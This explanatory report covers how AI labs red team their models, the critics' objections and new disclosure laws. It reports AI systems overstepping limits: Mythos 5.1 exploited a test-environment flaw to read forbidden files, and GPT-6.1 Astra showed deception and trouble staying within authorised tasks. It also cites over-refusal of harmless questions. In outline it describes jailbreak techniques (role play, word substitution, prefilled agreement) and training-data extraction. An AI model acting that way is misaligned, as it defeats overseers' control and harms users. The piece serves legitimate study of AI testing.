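| Tests of new kinds of input and output, such as images | Can catch the risks of a new ability before release | Among the hardest tests to get right, according to VentureBeat |
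| Open-ended testing by crowds or the public | Breadth, and a chance for the public to learn and take part | Less depth |

Expert red teaming was the broadest category, covering both frontier threats and in-depth testing of Anthropic's usage rules with specialists in subjects such as election interference and extremism. *Anthropic Explores Challenges and Methods in AI Red Teaming* (Moen, 2024) also described a project with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority in English, Tamil, Mandarin and Malay. Like OpenAI, Anthropic wanted each method to lead to an automated evaluation.

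Anthropic's main complaint was that developers may assess the same threat with different techniques, so nobody can compare the safety of their models objectively. Results from 2022 support this. The failure rate DeepMind measured rose more than tenfold when it changed the attacker, and Anthropic's reviewers could not agree on which attacks had worked.

The post ended with five requests to policymakers, as Moen lists them:

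- fund bodies such as NIST to write technical standards for red teaming
- fund independent government bodies and nonprofits that can test models with developers
- encourage a market for professional red teaming, with certification
- encourage companies to let vetted outsiders test their systems under safe conditions
- encourage companies to tie red teaming to clear conditions for building and releasing bigger models

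Anthropic already had a policy of the last kind. All five requests are for governments to fund or encourage something, and none would require a company to accept an outside tester or publish a result. Lazzaro noted that NIST had still not delivered the standards President Biden had ordered.

### How Google tested Gemini

Google's technical report *Gemini* (2023), on the first Gemini models, describes a more bureaucratic system than either rival's. The development team runs its own evaluations during training. At major milestones, a separate group runs "assurance evaluations" with questions it keeps out of training, and shares only general lessons with the development team. Developers could train a model to pass any repeatable test, but this arrangement makes that harder.

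Specialist staff also red teamed a December 2023 version of Gemini Ultra, the largest model, by playing imaginary attackers with particular skills and motives. These ranged from an unskilled person willing to spend several hours to someone able to fine-tune the model. Early versions were vulnerable to simple jailbreaks on violence, self-harm and dangerous substances, and Google says it used this finding to mitigate the problem in later models. In other tests, testers varied how hard they pushed the model. They found weaknesses in several policy areas even under mild pressure, and more under heavy pressure, but the report gives no rates.

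For Gemini Advanced, the paid chatbot, 164 employees in 24 countries did adversarial testing. They submitted more than 1,400 queries or conversations, about nine each, which is few for this kind of testing. Tens of thousands of other staff also tried the product and sent about 100,000 queries.

Google also gave "a small set of independent external groups" several weeks to test Gemini Ultra on subjects such as cybersecurity, weapons, autonomous replication and bias. Google set the scope, but the groups designed their own tests and wrote their reports independently. This gave them more freedom than testers who fill in a developer's form, but their access was narrower. They could send prompts and read replies but could not use the model from before safety training, and Google wanted most of the testing done with the safety filters on, as they would be for users.

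### What each lab disclosed

The three labs' early expert tests differ a good deal in what outsiders can learn from them.

| | OpenAI, GPT-4 | Anthropic, biology | Google, Gemini Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | More than 50, with 41 named | Leading biosecurity experts, without names or a number | A small set of groups, without names or a number |
| Time | 10 to 40 hours each, according to testers | More than 150 hours in all | "A number of weeks" |
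| Access | Early versions, some with minimal mitigations | No monitoring or enforcement tools | Safety-trained model; some groups could turn off some filters |
| Published findings | Descriptions of risks, with example prompts and replies | General conclusions | None from the outside groups |

OpenAI disclosed the most about its outside testers and what they found. Anthropic's 2022 dataset is more open than anything in the table because other researchers can reanalyse the attacks, but it covers crude misuse by amateurs. Google described its internal procedures in the most detail. Its omission of the outside groups' findings is the hardest to justify, since those groups also examined bias and factual accuracy, and publishing those results would not help anyone cause harm.

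### Recent Claude and Gemini documents

Anthropic now names some of its outside testers and gives them much deeper access. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, Anthropic says it gave the American and British governments' AI testing bodies versions of its model ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded. Testers also received details of the defences, a list of known weaknesses and live scores from the classifiers. They could attack the model first and the safeguards afterwards, so they didn't have to guess which had stopped them. The system card for Claude Opus 5 also names an outside tester, the UK AI Security Institute, which ran cyber tests.

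Anthropic also invites the public to attack its models. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes how participants got past the defences by using role play or replacing harmful words with innocent ones. HackerOne earns money from such contests and bounties, so it has a reason to praise them, but the weaknesses were real and Anthropic then had to re-examine them. Another Anthropic system card has sections on external red teaming and a live bug bounty, both for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads.

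In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports internal and external red teaming of the cyber safeguards. It also says that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic reports that an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach. The company rated the incident low severity and said it was reporting the incident for transparency.

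Google's documents have improved less. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), paid outside groups tested only the most capable models, not the cheaper Flash versions. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, they had black-box access to a preview labelled 05-06 but no access to the final version. If that label is a date, as it appears to be, they tested the preview after an earlier version was already public, since Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that the model had been released without a model card. A Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that the documents were coming.

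Google published the safety results for Gemini 3 Pro with the model. In the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind promises more essential information than in earlier cards. Its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* explains how the company used literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own judgement to draw up scenarios for severe harm. The company acknowledges that its estimates of the harm are highly uncertain. Google still does not name the outside testers. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomed the better timing but did not understand why Google withheld the names, since named testers could confirm or dispute the company's account.

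## The critics' case and the points on which the sides part

Google's unnamed testers fit a wider pattern in what companies disclose. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) documented that pattern by comparing six exercises. Five were company tests of DeepMind's Gopher, Anthropic's Claude 1 and Claude 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing Chat, and the sixth was a public event at the 2023 DEF CON hacking convention. The researchers, all at Carnegie Mellon University, also surveyed 104 papers on red teaming and jailbreaks, read public comments sent to NIST and held a workshop with outside experts.

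They found that the exercises differed in almost everything that would determine their worth:

- **Purpose.** Some testers looked for a particular danger, such as a threat to national security. More often they looked for "harmful" behaviour in general.
- **The thing tested.** Some testers had a version without safeguards, while others had only the public product.
- **Testers, time and methods.** Two companies reported six or seven months of testing before release. Crowdworkers had 30 to 50 minutes per task, so they kept returning to subjects where attacks came easily.
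- **What followed.** Companies published examples of harmful output in only three of the six cases. None gave the full cost, and many were vague about what they had fixed.

Security theater means measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much. Feffer and colleagues apply the phrase more narrowly than their subtitle, "Silver Bullet or Security Theater?", might suggest. They accept that companies may use red teaming effectively in private, and note that in all six cases it exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. But they argue that presenting it as a cure for every risk, mainly to calm regulators, comes close to security theater. If a company doesn't say what its testers found or what it changed, the exercise can become a stamp of approval.

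The critics' complaint about the research papers is weaker. They classed 69 of the 104 as dealing only with risks whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 as dealing only with risks they think nobody would accept in any context, such as leaks of private data. They argue that the first group gets too much attention, and that training against disputed harms has produced models that refuse harmless questions, including one about buying a can of Coke. But the division between the groups is shaky. They count phishing emails as never acceptable, although companies send fake ones to their own staff as training. They also concede that researchers often ask a model how to build a bomb only because its developer has promised it will refuse, so an answer shows that the safeguard is brittle.

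### A borrowed word

A week before OpenAI released GPT-4, Heidy Khlaaf, then at the security firm Trail of Bits, argued in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) that AI companies were misusing the term "red teaming". She pointed out that a red team in computer security stages an attack to see whether an organisation can detect it and respond. People who red team a language model are studying the harm the system might do, which engineers call safety, whereas security is about protecting the system from outside threats.

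Khlaaf thought "boundary testing" or "stress testing" would be a more accurate name than "red teaming". She said the distinction was not pedantic, because a company that borrows the name of a rigorous procedure without its rigour may give people a false sense of assurance.

Khlaaf also had a more basic objection, that nobody can draw up a complete list of a general-purpose language model's risks because its uses have no set limits. Safety engineers judge a system against the conditions in which it is meant to work. A self-driving car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city, and aviation regulators certify a particular design of aircraft rather than aircraft in general. Khlaaf proposed a separate risk assessment for each intended use. That would suit a hospital adopting a chatbot for one task much better than it would suit OpenAI, whose customers decide what to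 use ChatGPT for.

### What lies outside the model

At DEF CON in 2023, volunteers spent two and a half days trying to make models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others misbehave. The contest was modelled on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and the White House took part. A week later, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and Metcalf (2023), in *Can We Red Team Our Way to AI Accountability?*, praised the organisers for opening red teaming to amateurs but warned against the hype. Singh and Metcalf worked at Data & Society, a research institute, and Blili-Hamelin belonged to one of the event's partner organisations.

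"Red-teaming is not a plan," Singh and colleagues wrote. It finds flaws in existing plans. They thought it could serve only one of the five principles in the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, the one about safe and effective systems. The other four were protection from discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. A tester can catch a model giving a prejudiced answer, as several did with GPT-4, but cannot give a rejected job applicant a right of appeal. For that, Singh and colleagues wanted laws, regulations and enforcement.

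Aviv Ovadya, who had tested GPT-4, was worried about institutions. In Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says*, an interview from the month of the model's release, he said that traditional red teaming mostly protects the system being tested, while GPT-4 could damage public goods such as trust. Even if OpenAI trains GPT-4 to refuse to write scam emails, scammers can still use another model to target a bank's customers.

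Ovadya proposed adding "violet teaming", a name that combines the red of security's attackers with the blue of its defenders. Developers would give early access to people building defences for society, such as tools that use the same technology to detect fraud or manipulation. He also wanted randomly chosen panels of citizens to help decide what companies may release.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) shows that the complaint persisted after GPT-4. Its central criticism is that testers still focus on flaws in individual models and overlook what happens when models, users and their surroundings interact.

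OpenAI had accepted part of this argument from the start. In the GPT-4 system card, it warned that several banks relying on the model for strategic advice might all make the same mistake at once, and said that powerful systems need testing in context. A developer can fairly reply that it can repair its own model but not the banking system. But this doesn't address Ovadya's request for early access, which only the developer can grant. In December 2024 OpenAI invited outside safety and security researchers to apply for such access (*Early access for safety testing*). The programme's stated aims were to understand risks and develop evaluations, so it only partly matched what he had in mind.

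### Discovery or assurance?

The labs and their critics largely agree that red teaming is good for discovering problems. OpenAI wrote in the card that its expert testing was very useful but "not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks". In a footnote citing Khlaaf, who had commented on drafts, the company said it was adopting clearer terminology to avoid "false assurances" but would keep "red team" in that document for simplicity. It continued to use the term, naming its pool of experts the Red Teaming Network six months later and using it in the title of its 2024 white paper.

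The two sides disagree about what people outside the labs can conclude from red teaming. The White House put it first among the companies' 2023 commitments, which suggests an established procedure whose results deserve some trust. But Feffer and colleagues report that when NIST asked for comments, even companies with red teaming experience asked it for concrete guidance.

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy went further than OpenAI's GPT-4 system card by allowing the company to release a dangerous model if experts tried hard to misuse it and failed. The policy thus counted their failure as evidence of safety, and the strength of that evidence depends on how extensively they searched for ways to misuse the model.

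A standard statistical rule gives a rough upper limit on the success rate of attacks when every test attack has failed. If *n* independent attacks each have the same chance *p* of working, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after 1,000 failed attacks, the success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the public then made a million similar attempts, about 3,000 could succeed.

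Real attacks don't follow this model neatly. Experts are more skilled than most users, so their failure to find a jailbreak is more reassuring than the rule implies. But users have no deadline, and once one of them finds a jailbreak, the rest can copy it.

OpenAI answers that red teaming is only one of its mechanisms, alongside automated evaluations, usage rules and monitoring. That is a sensible way to run a product, but it also supports the critics' narrower point, since a government or customer who hears only that experts red teamed a model has learned little about how safe it is.

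### Can testers be independent if the lab picks them?

Nathan Labenz has given the most detailed criticism of how OpenAI ran its GPT-4 red teaming exercise. Labenz worked at Waymark, a company that makes video adverts with AI, and got access to the model as a customer in August 2022. He then asked to join the red team. In November 2023, just after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, Labenz told the story in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* and in a podcast that 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, later replayed at length. His account is one participant's recollection of events a year earlier.

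Labenz recalls about 30 testers, of whom only half were active and most had little idea how to write effective prompts. OpenAI gave them little direction or feedback and told them not to run benchmarks, the standard question sets that researchers use to compare models. Labenz took no pay and says he worked 80 hours a week for two months, or roughly 640 hours in total. Other testers told Murgia they had spent 10 to 40 hours. Labenz therefore knew the model unusually well, and probably expected more commitment from the others than OpenAI had asked of them.

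Late in the project, OpenAI supplied a version it expected to refuse unsafe requests. Labenz says he got around the refusals within minutes by beginning the model's reply himself with a few words of agreement. When he reported this, OpenAI's staff told him they couldn't reproduce it, and he offered them screenshots.

He had also begun asking how the company planned to control this model and more powerful ones, and the staff said they couldn't tell him. Friends in AI safety research advised him to approach OpenAI's board. The board member he spoke to had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it. Another tester told OpenAI about his conversations, and the company removed him from the programme for talking to people outside it. The board member then wrote that she had heard he was "guilty of indiscretions" and that she would handle the matter internally.

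OpenAI had some reason to object, because Labenz had discussed an unreleased product with outsiders. But the board was the right place to raise a safety concern. If his account is right, the team whose work he was criticising could both end his access and give a board member reasons not to trust him. A tester in that position isn't independent, even if he can write any prompts he likes.

Labenz also reports that after he urged OpenAI to tell future testers more, the company acknowledged that it had learned a lot from the first round and would do some things differently. His opinion improved when OpenAI launched ChatGPT with a weaker model and much better safeguards than he had seen. He had supported releasing GPT-4 all along. His criticism is compatible with the praise other testers expressed to Murgia, because he left in the autumn of 2022, months before the release, and some of them saw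 the model become safer after early problems.

The labs' stronger reply is that they now give some outsiders more freedom. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes independent labs applying their own methods to early versions of a model, and says this began with GPT-4. The Alignment Research Center had only limited access to GPT-4, but SecureBio's separate report on GPT-6.2 Astra shows that an outside group can now publish findings under its own name. OpenAI still decides who gets access, and members of its Red Teaming Network may have to keep their findings confidential.

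In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed a way for researchers to test models without being chosen by the companies. Companies would promise not to sue researchers who test their models in good faith or suspend those researchers' accounts. An episode that Feffer and colleagues recount shows why researchers might want this. A group found a way to make ChatGPT reveal its training data, notified OpenAI, and published its paper 90 days later. OpenAI then made the attack less likely to work and changed its terms of use to forbid it, so anyone who repeated the attack to check the fix would have broken the terms. A safe harbor would remove that obstacle, but it wouldn't give researchers access to models before release.

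Three American states have started to make some of the decisions about disclosure and auditing that companies used to make themselves. The requirements below come from *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

| Law | Takes effect | Main requirements for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days |
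| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028 |

Only the Illinois audits directly address independence, and no company has to undergo one yet. The incident reports resemble an idea from Heather Frase, another GPT-4 tester Murgia interviewed, who wanted a public ledger of language model incidents like those for consumer fraud. But a duty to report incidents does not by itself make the reports public.

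### Do findings change a release?

Labenz asked OpenAI staff whether GPT-4 had to meet any set conditions before release, and what would happen if a more powerful model couldn't be controlled. They said they couldn't discuss it. About a year later, Anthropic at least answered that kind of question publicly in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Feffer and colleagues found problematic behaviour in all six of their cases and no decision to withhold a model in any of them. They suspect that conflicting interests will probably keep a company's own staff from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while outsiders who might recommend it have no power to block it. The absence of withheld models is less damning than it sounds, because the researchers looked for public reports of red teaming, and companies mostly publish those about models they have released. A model that failed and was never released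 would rarely have appeared in the sample.

The labs would reply that findings do change the product, and the earlier cases of DALL-E 2 and GPT-4o support them. Labenz offers a counterexample, a prompt he submitted in the format OpenAI had requested. It told GPT-4 to act as a hacker, extract personal details from a target and avoid being caught, under threat of jail. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had trained its models to refuse malicious cybersecurity requests. Yet Labenz says that the same prompt worked on every version until GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, and that a subtler wording worked even then, although he had reported the problem after each update. His example shows that a tester could report a blatant failure through the proper channel and still see it more than a year later, though a single prompt can't show how often OpenAI left findings unrepaired.

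OpenAI feared that launching GPT-4 would intensify racing between developers and lower safety standards, and gave this as one reason for spending six months on safety work first. It recruited forecasters with good records in prediction contests to estimate how different launch plans would affect the race. They predicted that waiting another six months would slow it, as would a quieter publicity campaign than GPT-3's. OpenAI released the model in March 2023 without the extra delay. The forecasters had not recommended a date, and OpenAI called its forecasting method experimental, but it did publish their prediction that waiting would reduce a danger it took seriously.

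Later reports suggest that the race shortened testing. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that some of OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressure to rush their tests of GPT-4o to meet a launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate new models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary by Investing.com, attributes this to eight people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* compares the few days for testing the reasoning model o3 with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient.

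That may well be true of tests a computer can rerun overnight, but expert testing is harder to shorten. The GPT-4 testers' hours would fit into a working week, but they spread them over months, which gave OpenAI time to fix problems and send back new versions. With only a few days, testers can still find a flaw, but the company has little time to fix it and let them try again. Not every schedule has stayed that short. SecureBio had about three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in 2026.

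OpenAI has also held back a model after bad test results. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, described the company's decision to drop the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported increased deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. The case shows that test results can stop a launch, but these were alignment tests rather than red teaming, and OpenAI applied its own standards. It remains unclear whether an outside red teamer's finding could stop a launch.
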